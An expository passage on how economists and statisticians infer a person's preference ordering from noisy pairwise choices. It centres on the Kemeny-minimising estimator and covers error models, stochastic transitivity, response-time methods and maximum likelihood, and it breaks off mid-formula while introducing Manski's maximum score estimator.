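# Estimating a preference ordering from noisy choices: the Kemeny-minimising estimator, its consistency and its sample complexity

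## Choices, preferences and mistakes: the estimation problem

Preference estimation means working out how a person ranks a set of options from their choices. In the simplest data, the person faces two options at a time, such as two lotteries or two baskets of groceries, and picks one. People sometimes pick the option they like less, and then often no ordering agrees with all their choices. An analyst can still search a set of candidate orderings for the one that contradicts the fewest choices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, named this rule the Kemeny-minimising estimator and proved that, under certain conditions, the estimate approaches the person's true preference as the number of choices grows.

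Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries. The lotteries paid tokens, worth five cents each, according to the roll of a fair four-sided die. In one pair, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 tokens on two faces and 94 on the other two. The second lottery is worth 7.25 tokens more on average, but a cautious person might well prefer the first. The students faced this pair three times, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats, and 39% of them changed their answer at least once. The experiment had ten pairs, and 90% of the students switched on at least one. Nearly all the switching occurred on the four pairs without an obvious winner.

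A student who chooses the first of two lotteries on one screen and the second when the same pair appears again has given two answers that no strict ranking of the lotteries can fit. Such reversals are common. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed 155 people the same 47 pairs of gambles four times each, and found that two answers to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, use a simple model to estimate error rates from such figures. If each answer is a mistake with probability e, independently of the others, then two answers to the same question differ when exactly one is a mistake, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If all pairs are equally hard, disagreement of 19.3% gives e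 of about 0.11. At that rate, a person would answer all 47 questions without a mistake about once in 200 attempts.

It is disputed whether changed answers are mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva also asked seven of their questions three times in a row, and told the students in advance. Even then, 71% gave different answers to the same question, and most of them explained afterwards that they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom and teaches in a different building each day, so her choices vary although she makes no errors. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, list six common explanations for changed answers, only one of which is noisy maximisation.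 The estimation problem makes the simplifying assumption that the person has one fixed preference and chooses the better option more often than the worse one. This describes someone who hedges but leans towards the better lottery, but not the professor, whose ranking itself changes.

### Preferences and the record of choices

Let X be the set of options. A preference ≽ is a relation on X, meaning the set of ordered pairs (x, y) for which x is at least as good as y, written x ≽ y. Chambers and colleagues require preferences to be complete and continuous. A preference is complete if, for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It is continuous if, whenever x is not at least as good as y, the same is true of every pair of options close enough to x and y. Without continuity, we could learn nothing from a finite number of answers about options that the person never saw.

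Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ~ y, means that both hold. A preference is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. The general theory does not assume transitivity, although the word "ordering" usually implies it.

Three gambles from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky illustrate intransitive preference. Gamble A gives a 29% chance of $5.00, gamble C a 38% chance of $4.50, and gamble E a 46% chance of $4.00. Suppose a person chooses the larger prize when the probabilities differ by less than ten percentage points, and the more likely prize otherwise. This person takes A over C and C over E, but E over A, because the probabilities of A and E differ by 17 points. Three such questions have eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles. With five gambles and ten questions there are 1,024 patterns, of which only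 120 fit a strict ordering. Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people and found very few who repeated a cyclic pattern, which suggests that most cycles in such data come from noise.

A binary choice problem is an unordered pair {x, y} from which the person must choose exactly one option. An experiment of size n is a list of n such problems. The analyst records the answers in a revealed relation Rₙ, where x Rₙ y means that the person chose x from {x, y}. This record is sparse. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, so an experiment with 60 different questions leaves 4,890 pairs untested, and if the options are lotteries or quantities of goods, there are infinitely many pairs. To infer the missing choices, the analyst has to restrict the search to a class of preferences P, such as those that follow expected utility theory, in which a person weights the utility of each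 prize by its probability.

### Exact rationalisation

The older approach in economics does not allow for mistakes. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists infer preferences from purchases, and Sydney Afriat turned the proposal into a complete test in 1967. In this approach, a preference rationalises the data if it agrees with every observed choice. If a consumer buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y would have cost strictly less, the consumer could have bought y plus a little more of every good, so x must be strictly better for anyone who likes having more.

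Data satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if no chain of such comparisons runs in a circle with a strict comparison in it. Afriat proved that GARP is also sufficient. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the proof, which is constructive. Write xₜ for the bundle that the consumer buys on occasion t and pₜ for the prices. If GARP holds, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers mₜ such that

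uₛ ≤ uₜ + mₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all occasions s and t.

A linear programme can find these numbers. Then U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + mₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)] is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that explains every purchase.

A shopper can fail the test with just two purchases. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear for $9 when one apple and four pears would have cost $6. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one apple and four pears for $9 when the first basket would have cost $6. Together the purchases imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which no increasing utility function allows. The second purchase may have been a slip, but the result is the same whether the shopper slipped once in a thousand purchases or buys at random. Passing the test doesn't rule out mistakes either, since a slip may agree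 with some other preference, which the analyst will then take for the true one.

Afriat later relaxed the test by measuring how much of the budget a consumer seems to waste (a third, in the example). In 1982, Hal Varian used the exact approach to bound the preferences that could explain a set of purchases. But Afriat's measure of waste depends on prices and budgets, and a choice between two lotteries involves neither.

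Choices made without prices also raise a problem that economists call partial observability. A person who must take exactly one option, and takes x over y, has shown that x ≽ y but not that x ≻ y, since someone who is indifferent also has to take something. Total indifference, the preference under which every option is as good as every other, therefore rationalises any data, including reversals and cycles. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, trace the problem to what counts as an observation. Refuting transitivity requires observing that x ≽ y, that y ≽ z, and that x is *not* at least as good as z, and forced choices never reveal the last of these. In Afriat's setting, we can infer a strict preference when the rejected option would have left money over.

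Dohmen and Gerasimou quote Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak, who in 1959 considered treating every inconsistency as indifference and warned that this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Dohmen and Gerasimou's own experiment tested a more disciplined version of the idea. They showed 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each and allowed for indifference where repeated choices pointed to it. About a quarter of the subjects behaved as maximisers of some utility function throughout. For the rest, no utility function could explain every choice, even after allowing for genuine indifference.

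### What an estimator can promise

Statisticians deal with noisy data by not requiring a perfect fit. An estimator here is any rule that takes the recorded choices and returns one preference from the class P. This definition includes bad rules, so the interest lies in what can be proved about a particular rule.

In the simplest case, there are two options, the person strictly prefers one of them, and the analyst can ask the same question repeatedly and get independent answers. The natural estimator picks the option chosen more often. If the person chooses the better option with probability 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the majority is wrong or tied after n answers at no more than exp(−0.02n). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so the estimator is consistent, meaning that the estimate converges in probability to the true preference. After 150 answers, the chance of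 error is below 5%.

In the general problem the estimate can be nearly right, so a sample-complexity guarantee needs two tolerances, an error η in the estimated preference and a probability of failure δ. The sample complexity N(η, δ) is the smallest number n such that, for every sample size of at least n choices, the estimate lies within η of the true preference with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever preference in P is true.

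An estimator can be consistent even when no single sample size is large enough for every person. Suppose the analyst knows only that the person chooses the better option with some probability above one half. The majority rule is consistent for every such person. But if the probability is 0.501, the same bound gives a sample size of about 1.5 million answers, and this number grows without limit as the probability approaches one half.

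### Predicting choices and recovering the ordering

An analyst may want an estimate to predict the person's next choice, on questions of the same kind as before, or to recover the preference itself. Much of the theory exists because an estimate can do one of these well and the other badly.

*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives an example. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person prefers larger numbers and never makes a mistake. The analyst asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of questions, there is a smallest number that has come up, say 0.001. A candidate utility function can increase with x from 0.001 upwards, but also rise steeply enough as x falls from 0.001 to 0 that 0 ends up above 1. This function is continuous and agrees with every answer, yet it ranks the worst option as the best.

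The candidate is an excellent predictor but a poor estimate of the preference itself. If the next pair consists of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the candidate can go wrong only when one of them is below 0.001, which happens about 0.2% of the time. To measure its distance from the true preference, think of each preference as a region of the unit square, made up of the pairs (x, y) with x ≽ y. The candidate's region contains the point (0, 1), and the nearest point in the true region is (½, ½), about 0.71 away. As more questions are asked, the smallest number in them will get closer to 0, and so will the rate of wrong predictions. But there will always be a new candidate of the same shape, and it will be at least as far from the true preference.

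Good prediction is enough for someone who wants to forecast more of the same choices, but an adviser who must choose on the person's behalf among options that rarely came up needs to recover the preference itself, as does an economist who wants to know how heavily the person discounts the future. Good prediction guarantees recovery only if every candidate far from the true preference predicts noticeably worse, which requires conditions on the class P and on the questions. If the person errs on 11% of questions, the true preference itself mispredicts 11% of the choices, so a candidate's error rate should be compared with 11% rather than with zero.

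### Where the ideas came from

In 1938 the statistician Maurice Kendall measured the agreement between two rankings by counting the pairs of items they put in opposite order. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny used a distance of this kind to combine several people's rankings into the one closest to them all. The estimator for noisy choices uses the same distance but applies it to one person's recorded choices instead of several people's rankings.

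Work on prediction came from computer science, where Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in 1984. A PAC learner should, with high probability, find a rule that makes few errors on new cases after seeing a finite number of examples. Economists later applied the idea to choice functions and consumer demand. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) applied it to pairwise choices under uncertainty. They were concerned about overfitting, in which a flexible theory fits the data closely but predicts badly. They measured a theory's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which the theory can accommodate every possible pattern of answers.

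In 1978 Andreu Mas-Colell showed that preferences fitted to more and more demand data converge to the true preference, under conditions on the demand function. *Preference Identification*, an early version of the 2021 article, proved convergence for pairwise choices, still on the assumption that the person never errs. The published article kept an error-free model and added a second one with random questions and random mistakes. For the second model, Chambers and colleagues based the estimator on Kemeny's distance and derived its rate of convergence from the theory of VC dimension, which was developed for prediction.

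## The assumption that the better option is chosen more often

An analyst who wants to learn a preference from choices that include mistakes has to assume something about the mistakes. Chambers and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to choose the option they prefer. When a person with preference ≽ faces the pair {x, y}, they choose x with probability q(≽; x, y) and y otherwise, and q(≽; x, y) > ½ whenever x ≻ y. The only other restriction on the mistakes is a technical condition that lets us average q over random pairs.

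The probability may therefore differ from pair to pair in any way. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums may take the apple over the pear 99% of the time and the pear over the plum only 51% of the time. Mistakes need not become rarer when more is at stake. A person who likes money may take $2 over $1 nine times in ten, but $100 over $1 only six times in ten. People with different preferences may also make different kinds of mistakes, since q depends on ≽. When x ~ y, neither choice is a mistake and q can take any value from 0 to 1. The analyst can compute the Kemeny-minimising estimate without knowing any of these probabilities.

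The assumption rules out mistakes that a person makes more often than not. Suppose an investor prefers the cheaper of two funds, but a confusing fee table leads them to pick the more expensive one 70% of the time. An analyst relying on the assumption will conclude that the investor prefers the more expensive fund.

### Stronger error models

Most statistical work on choice assumes more than that the better option is chosen more often. In the table, u is a utility function that represents the preference, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

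| Error model | Probability of choosing x when x ≻ y | As the options become equally good |
|---|---|---|
| General assumption | any value above ½ | may approach ½ |
| Constant error rate | 1 − e, with e < ½ | stays at 1 − e |
| Bradley–Terry (logit) | 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(x) − u(y)])) | approaches ½ |
| Thurstone | Φ([u(x) − u(y)] / σ) | approaches ½ |
| Fixed margin | at least ½ + γ, with γ > 0 | stays at or above ½ + γ |

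A constant error rate is the simplest of these models, but it conflicts with one of the best-established findings in psychology. When people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder, they are right more often when the difference is larger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces the same pattern in economics to a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, in which people accepted or refused bets. They chose the better option more often when the estimated difference in utility was larger.

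The Bradley–Terry model, which economists call logit, makes this assumption. A utility difference of 0.1 gives the better option 52.5% of the choices, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. In Thurstone's model, a normally distributed error is added to each option's utility every time a person chooses, and they take the option with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 1, the same three utility differences give 54%, 84% and 99.9%.

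Both models satisfy the general assumption, but they allow stronger conclusions from the same data. Suppose a person chooses z over x 60% of the time and z over y 80% of the time. Under either model, x must be better than y because the person chooses x over z more often than y over z, even though the person never compared x with y. Under the general assumption alone, the frequencies imply only that z is at least as good as x and as y, so an analyst who relies on that assumption has to ask about more pairs.

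The last row of the table gives a stronger condition, which requires the better option's advantage to be at least some fixed amount γ for every pair. Learning theorists call this Massart noise. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't meet this condition if the options vary continuously, because some pairs then have arbitrarily close utilities. To guarantee a 60% majority under that model, we would have to exclude every pair whose utilities differ by less than about 0.41. The estimator can converge without a fixed margin, but the margin affects how many choices the analyst needs.

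### Stochastic transitivity

Let p(x, y) be the probability that a given person chooses x from {x, y}. If the person's preference is transitive, the general assumption implies that if p(x, y) ≥ ½ and p(y, z) ≥ ½, then p(x, z) ≥ ½. Amos Tversky tested this condition, called weak stochastic transitivity, in the 1969 article that introduced the gambles A, C and E. He noted that violations of it "cannot be attributable to inconsistency alone".

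Under this assumption, weak stochastic transitivity can fail only among options that are equally good. If p(x, y) ≥ ½, the person cannot strictly prefer y to x, since p(x, y) would then be below ½. Preferences are complete, so x ≽ y. Likewise, p(y, z) ≥ ½ implies y ≽ z, and transitivity gives x ≽ z. If x ≻ z, then p(x, z) > ½, which satisfies the condition. Otherwise x ~ z, so the person is indifferent between all three options, and the error model does not restrict p(x, z).

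The Bradley–Terry model also implies strong stochastic transitivity. If x is better than y and y is better than z, the person chooses x over z at least as often as they choose x over y or y over z, because u(x) − u(z) is the sum of u(x) − u(y) and u(y) − u(z). The general assumption does not imply this. Under it, a person who chooses x over y and y over z 90% of the time may choose x over z only 55% of the time.

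A violation of weak stochastic transitivity is evidence against the combination of a transitive preference and the error model. If we don't assume transitivity, choice frequencies on a finite set of options cannot refute the error model, because as long as no frequency is exactly one half, we can define x ≻ y to mean that the person chooses x more often than y. The assumption then holds by definition.

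Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a different account of variable choices, a mixture model. The person has a transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes at random from one choice to the next. Any single ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x". Averaging over rankings therefore gives

1 ≤ p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2,

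which psychologists call the triangle inequality. The professor who always meets her student at the place nearest her classroom satisfies it. In the example she picks the alumni centre over the library on 20 of 30 occasions, the library over the coffee shop on 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre on 20 of 30. The three probabilities add up to exactly 2, but the majorities run in a circle, so she violates weak stochastic transitivity.

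A second professor makes the first two choices 90% of the time and picks the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time. These probabilities add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them, but they fit a person with one fixed ranking who makes mistakes on 10%, 10% and 30% of the three questions. Each professor passes one test and fails the other, so which test to use depends on whether we think people's preferences change or people make mistakes.

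### Evidence from repeated choices

Experiments have long found choice reversals, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite John Hey and Chris Orme's 1994 study of lottery choices, among others. A reversal rate, such as the 19.3% in Spicer and colleagues' gambles, cannot test the assumption by itself, because the formula 2e(1 − e) gives the same rate for an error probability e of 0.11 as for 0.89. The rate measures how noisy the choices are, but not whether most of them go to the better option.

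Tests of stochastic transitivity are more informative because they check whether the majorities on different pairs are consistent with a single ordering. Tversky's main experiment used five gambles and presented each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. He reported violations of weak stochastic transitivity, but Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and argued that transitive preferences with noise could explain the violations.

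Twenty repetitions per pair are few for identifying the preference of someone who is close to indifferent. Suppose a person ranks three gambles x ≻ y ≻ z and chooses the better one 55% of the time on every pair. On any one pair, the worse gamble has a 25% chance of winning a majority of the 20 choices. The three observed majorities then form a cycle about 12% of the time, even though the preference is transitive and the error model holds.

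Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality instead, using Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations no more often than the roughly 5% expected by chance if the inequality were true. This supports their mixture model, but both conditions are easy to satisfy on a single set of three options. Three choice probabilities drawn uniformly at random satisfy weak stochastic transitivity three quarters of the time and the triangle inequality two thirds of the time.

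Regenwetter and colleagues also object to the idea of error itself. They find it reasonable to treat variation as error when a person is highly consistent, but they call a theory that allows error rates near 50% "unsatisfying", and participants often choose one option close to half the time. The assumption that the person chooses the better option more often than not allows such rates. But a high error rate may only mean that the options are almost equally good. In the Bradley–Terry model, an error rate of 45% corresponds to a utility difference of 0.2, compared with 2.2 for an error rate of 10%.

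True-and-error models combine the two accounts. In these models, a person may change preference between sessions but keeps one preference within a session, and makes mistakes at a rate that depends on the pair. Within a session, such a person meets the general assumption as long as every error rate is below one half. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this approach with the mixture model, in which the person draws a new preference for every choice.

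Later experiments also found violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's task, in which many individuals violated the condition in a predictable way. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, analysed two further experiments with lotteries. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices, facing each of 20 pairs 12 times under each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people faced each of ten pairs 20 times, with four seconds for each choice. On average, 20.8% of the possible cycles of options in the first experiment and 15.4% in the second violated weak stochastic transitivity. The original experimenters picked these lotteries to study intransitive choice, so the rates are probably higher than for everyday options. Even so, an analyst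 who searches only among transitive preferences should expect the error model to hold approximately at best.

### When the majority picks the worse option

All of these tests treat the option that the person usually chooses as the better one. In *Time Will Tell*, which appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that this need not be so. They work with a random utility model, in which the person chooses x from {x, y} whenever

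u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0,

where ε is a random error with mean zero. The better option is the one with the higher u, which is also the one with the higher utility on average. If ε is symmetric around zero, a positive and a negative error of the same size are equally likely, and the better option wins a majority. If ε is skewed, it may not.

Suppose x and y are two restaurants, and u(x) − u(y) = 1. The error is +9 with probability 0.2 and −2.25 with probability 0.8, so its mean is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. On one evening in five the person craves x, which is then better by 10. On the other four, y is better by 1.25. The person therefore chooses x only 20% of the time, even though x is better on average. An analyst who counts choices will conclude that the person prefers y, and more data will only make the analyst more confident. The same thing can happen with the pooled choices of many people, if a minority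 cares much more than the majority.

Without some restriction on the noise, we cannot infer from choice frequencies which option has the higher u. Suppose a person chooses x with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1. Let the realised utility of x minus that of the alternative be a with probability p and −b with probability 1 − p, where a and b are positive. The mean difference is pa − (1 − p)b, which is positive if a is large enough and negative if b is large enough, so the same p is compatible with either ranking.

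Skewed noise can also arise from an ordinary economic model. In an example from *Time Will Tell*, lottery x pays $20 with probability 1/20, and y pays $1 for certain. The person values $m at m^α, where a larger α means a greater taste for risk, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one choice to the next. The person picks the lottery only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. Even so, the lottery's expected utility exceeds y's by about 0.05 on average, because the difference is large when α is high.

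This example depends on how we scale utility, though. The function m^α gives $1 a utility of 1 for every α. If we divide by 20^α, so that $20 has a utility of 1, the person makes the same choice at every α, but the lottery's average advantage becomes about −0.05, so the certain dollar is now better on average. The person's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer either scale, whereas the 60% majority for the certain dollar is the same on both.

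The scaling problem is an argument for Tversky's approach, which defines x as preferred to y when the person chooses x more often. The assumption then holds by definition (ties aside), but it remains open whether the majority choices fit some preference in the class P. The general theory permits intransitive preferences, so it can accommodate even the professor's cycle. But the definition does not measure how much the person cares. A friend who knew about the craving might still say the first restaurant is better, and an adviser concerned with the person's average satisfaction would need evidence beyond the number of visits.

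### Response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose to get such evidence from the time that people take to choose. People usually decide faster when the options differ more in value. If this also holds for the difference the person feels at the moment of choice, a quick choice indicates a strong preference. Let Fₓ(t) be the share of x choices that the person makes within time t, and define F_y(t) in the same way for y. The data reveal a preference for x if

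p(y, x) F_y(t) ≤ p(x, y) Fₓ(t) for every time t.

The left side is the probability that the person chooses y within time t, and the right side is the probability that they choose x within time t. If equally large differences produce equally fast choices of x and of y, a choice within time t means that the chosen option was ahead by at least some amount d. The inequality then implies that, for every d, x is ahead by at least d at least as often as y is. Summing over all values of d shows that the average difference favours x or is zero. The analyst need not know how quickly response time falls as the difference grows.

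In the restaurant example, the person chooses x quickly, because it is then ahead by 10, and y slowly, because it is then ahead by only 1.25. After a short time they have chosen x on 20% of evenings and y on none. Given enough time, they have chosen y on 80% and x still on 20%. The inequality fails in both directions, so the analyst doesn't wrongly rank y first, but can't conclude that x is better either. The method can never rank the less often chosen option first, because for long enough times both Fₓ and F_y equal 1, and the condition becomes p(y, x) ≤ p(x, y). If the noise is symmetric, the method recovers every preference that the majorities would.

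Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, report how often the condition holds in an experiment by John Clithero with 31 people and 17 snacks. Slightly more than 60% of the choices revealed a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise. For the rest, the analyst must assume that the noise is symmetric or leave the preference undetermined.

Response times can also rank options that the person never compared directly. Suppose a person usually chooses both snack a and snack b over a reference snack z. For each of a and b, find the time by which the person has chosen it over z in half the trials. If the noise is symmetric and speed depends on utility in the same way for both comparisons with z, the snack with the shorter time is better. Combined with predictions from transitivity, these predictions were right for about 80% of the snack pairs, compared with about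 74% for a logit model. Where transitivity implied no ranking, the response-time predictions were right for about 65% of pairs. This rose towards 100% when Benkert and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large gap between the two times, which suggests that small gaps partly reflect differences in how quickly people respond to different comparisons.

In their study of intransitive preferences, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to test whether noise could explain the cycles in the two lottery experiments. The condition revealed a preference on every pair in 21% of the cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these cycles, 19% and 14% respectively were intransitive. Skewed noise around a transitive preference cannot produce such a pattern, but chance can, because the calculation treats frequencies observed over 12 to 20 repetitions of each question as the true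 probabilities. The most common cycles involved chains of small trade-offs. For example, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, and then gave up a much better chance for a lot more money.

In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) use response times to estimate preferences more accurately. Their main application is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person's evidence about options x and y starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting at an average rate v, which is positive if x is better. The person chooses x if the evidence reaches b before −b, and y otherwise. The probability of choosing x is then 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a utility difference of 2bv.

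Code a choice of x as z = 1 and a choice of y as z = −1, and let t be the response time. At the moment of choice the evidence equals bz, and on average it equals the drift times the average response time. So b·E[z] = v·E[t], or

E[z] / E[t] = v / b.

The better option is still chosen more often if the evidence starts at a random point, as long as the starting point is zero on average. Response times are positive, so E[z] has the same sign as the drift v, and the better option is chosen more than half the time. The model therefore supports the general assumption. But the assumption may fail if the evidence usually starts close to the boundary for the worse option, perhaps because that option is the default, since the starting point can then outweigh the drift.

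Echenique and colleagues estimate preferences by finding the function g of the two options that minimises the average of tg²/2 − zg over the recorded choices. For each pair, this expression's expected value is smallest when g is E[z]/E[t], which equals v/b. If the drift is a weighted sum of the differences between the options' attributes, the expected squared error in the estimated drift shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

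They tested the method on an experiment by Amasino and colleagues in which 100 people chose between an amount of money now and $10 later. For each person, they fitted the model to the first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The predictions were wrong 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a drift-diffusion model fitted to the choices alone, which amounts to logit, and 12.2% for a model in which two separate processes race to a threshold. Using response times therefore avoided about one error per 80 predictions compared with logit. These error rates don't show whether the noise is skewed, because a model can predict choices well whether or not the majority choice is the better one on average. Response times made more difference to the estimates. Including them raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of the participants, so these people looked more patient than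 they had from their choices alone.

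## The Kemeny-minimising estimator

The Kemeny-minimising estimator needs only the recorded choices and a class P of preferences. It is therefore useful when response times are missing, as they often are, or when an analyst does not want to commit to a particular error model. Chambers and colleagues define it in two steps.

The analyst first builds the revealed relation Rₙ, which contains the pair (x, y) if the person chose x from {x, y}. For each candidate preference ≽ in P, the analyst then counts the pairs that belong to Rₙ but not to ≽, and divides by the number of choices:

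dₙ(≽, Rₙ) = |Rₙ \ ≽| / n.

The estimate is a preference in P for which dₙ is smallest. There is always at least one, because the count is a whole number between 0 and n.

A complete preference omits the pair (x, y) only if y ≻ x. The disagreement count is therefore the number of times the person chose an option that the candidate ranks strictly below the rejected one. If the candidate has x ~ y, neither choice counts as a disagreement. Total indifference would always have the minimum count of zero, so P has to exclude it.

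Kemeny's distance between two relations is the size of their symmetric difference, meaning the number of pairs that belong to one relation but not to the other. Suppose the person chose x from {x, y}, so that Rₙ contains (x, y) but not (y, x). If the candidate has x ≻ y, it contains the same single pair, and the distance is 0. If it has y ≻ x, it contains (y, x) instead, and both pairs count towards the distance, which is 2. If it has x ~ y, it contains both pairs and the distance is 1, although the choice contradicts nothing. Over all the pairs that the analyst offered,

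Kemeny distance = 2 × disagreement count + number of ties.

Chambers and colleagues assume that, for every preference in P, a randomly drawn pair is a tie with probability zero. The disagreement count is then half the Kemeny distance, so the same preferences minimise both.

The definition treats Rₙ as a set, so asking the same question ten times adds at most two entries, one for each answer. This doesn't matter in the general theory, because the same pair almost never comes up twice. But pairs repeat often in an experiment with only a few options, so the analyst should count every choice separately.

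### An example with three options

Suppose a person compares each pair of the options a, b and c ten times. They choose a over b 8 times, b over c 7 times, and c over a 6 times. Let P consist of the six strict orderings, and write abc for the ordering that ranks a first and c last. This ordering contradicts the 2 choices of b over a, the 3 choices of c over b and the 6 choices of c over a, 11 choices in total.

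| Ordering | Contradicted on {a, b} | Contradicted on {b, c} | Contradicted on {a, c} | Disagreement count | Share of 30 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 37% |
| cab | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 43% |
| acb | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 50% |
| bca | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 50% |
| bac | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 57% |
| cba | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 63% |

The estimate is abc. The majorities form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. A relation that followed all three would contradict only 9 choices, and it would be the estimate if P included intransitive preferences. A strict ordering must go against at least one majority, and abc goes against the narrowest, the 6–4 result for c over a, so it contradicts two more choices than the cyclic relation. With so few comparisons, the cycle may be due to chance even if the person's preference is transitive.

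### Maximum likelihood

Counting contradictions may look crude, but it is the best-known method in statistics, maximum likelihood, when the error rate is the same for every pair. Suppose each choice is a mistake with probability e, where 0 < e < ½, independently of the others. If a strict candidate contradicts D of the n choices, then the probability of the recorded choices, supposing that candidate to be the true preference, is

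e^D (1 − e)^(n − D) = (1 − e)^n × (e / (1 − e))^D.

Since e is below one half, e/(1 − e) is below 1, and the probability falls as D rises. The candidate with the fewest contradictions therefore makes the data most probable. The chance of drawing these particular questions multiplies every candidate's likelihood by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which candidate has the highest likelihood.

The analyst does not need to know e, because the same ordering makes the data most probable for every e below one half. Its margin over the other orderings does depend on e. In the example, the data are ((1 − e)/e)² times as probable under abc as under cab, which is 16 times if e is 0.2 and 1.5 times if e is 0.45. If abc is the true ordering, the most likely value of e is the share of choices that contradict it, 11/30. At that error rate, an analyst who started with all six orderings equally probable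 would give a probability of 62% to abc and 69% to a being the best option.

The result changes if error rates differ across pairs. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, let the probability p of a correct comparison depend on how many places apart the two options are in the true ranking. Each choice that agrees with a candidate ordering then has weight ln(p/(1 − p)), and the most likely ordering has the largest total weight. If p is the same for all pairs, the weights are equal, so the most likely ordering is the one that agrees with the most choices.

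Suppose the person chooses correctly between neighbouring options 60% of the time and between the top and bottom options 80% of the time. The weights are then 0.41 and 1.39. The ordering abc agrees with 15 choices between neighbours and 4 between top and bottom, for a weighted total of 11.6. The ordering acb agrees with 7 choices between neighbours and 8 between top and bottom, for a total of 13.9, the highest of the six orderings. The lopsided result for a against b suggests that these two are far apart, and the closer results for the other two pairs suggest that c lies between them. The Kemeny-minimising estimate does not take this into account and remains abc.

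An analyst who knows the error rates can therefore learn more from the same data, but assuming the wrong rates may mean never finding the true preference. Suppose a person ranks three options abc, and chooses a over b 55% of the time, a over c 55% of the time and b over c 95% of the time. This satisfies the general assumption. An analyst who fits the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair will rank the options by how often they win, because the fitted utilities make each option's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. Option b wins 70% of its comparisons and a only 55%, so the fitted model puts b first, and more data will not correct it. In 100 comparisons of each pair, abc would on average contradict 95 choices and bac 105.

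### Prediction errors and maximum score

The disagreement count also counts failed predictions. Each candidate can be treated as a rule that predicts the person will choose whichever option it ranks higher. Under 0–1 loss, a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0. The average loss on the sample, called the empirical risk, is exactly dₙ. The Kemeny-minimising estimator is therefore an example of empirical risk minimisation, the standard approach in the theory of classification. The true preference predicts the more probable choice on every pair, so no rule can predict better on average. The proof that the estimator converges builds on this fact.

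Economists had already studied a special case. In 1975 Charles Manski introduced the maximum score estimator, with a partial proof that it converges, and Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*, completed the proof. Here each option is a list of measured attributes, such as the rent and commuting time of a flat, and its utility is a weighted sum of them, β·x. The person chooses x from {x, y} if

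β·(x − y) + ε ≥ 0,

where ε is a random error whose median is zero for every pair. Write zᵢ for the difference in attributes on question i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second. The score of a candidate list of weights b is

Sₙ(b) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ sgn(zᵢ·b),

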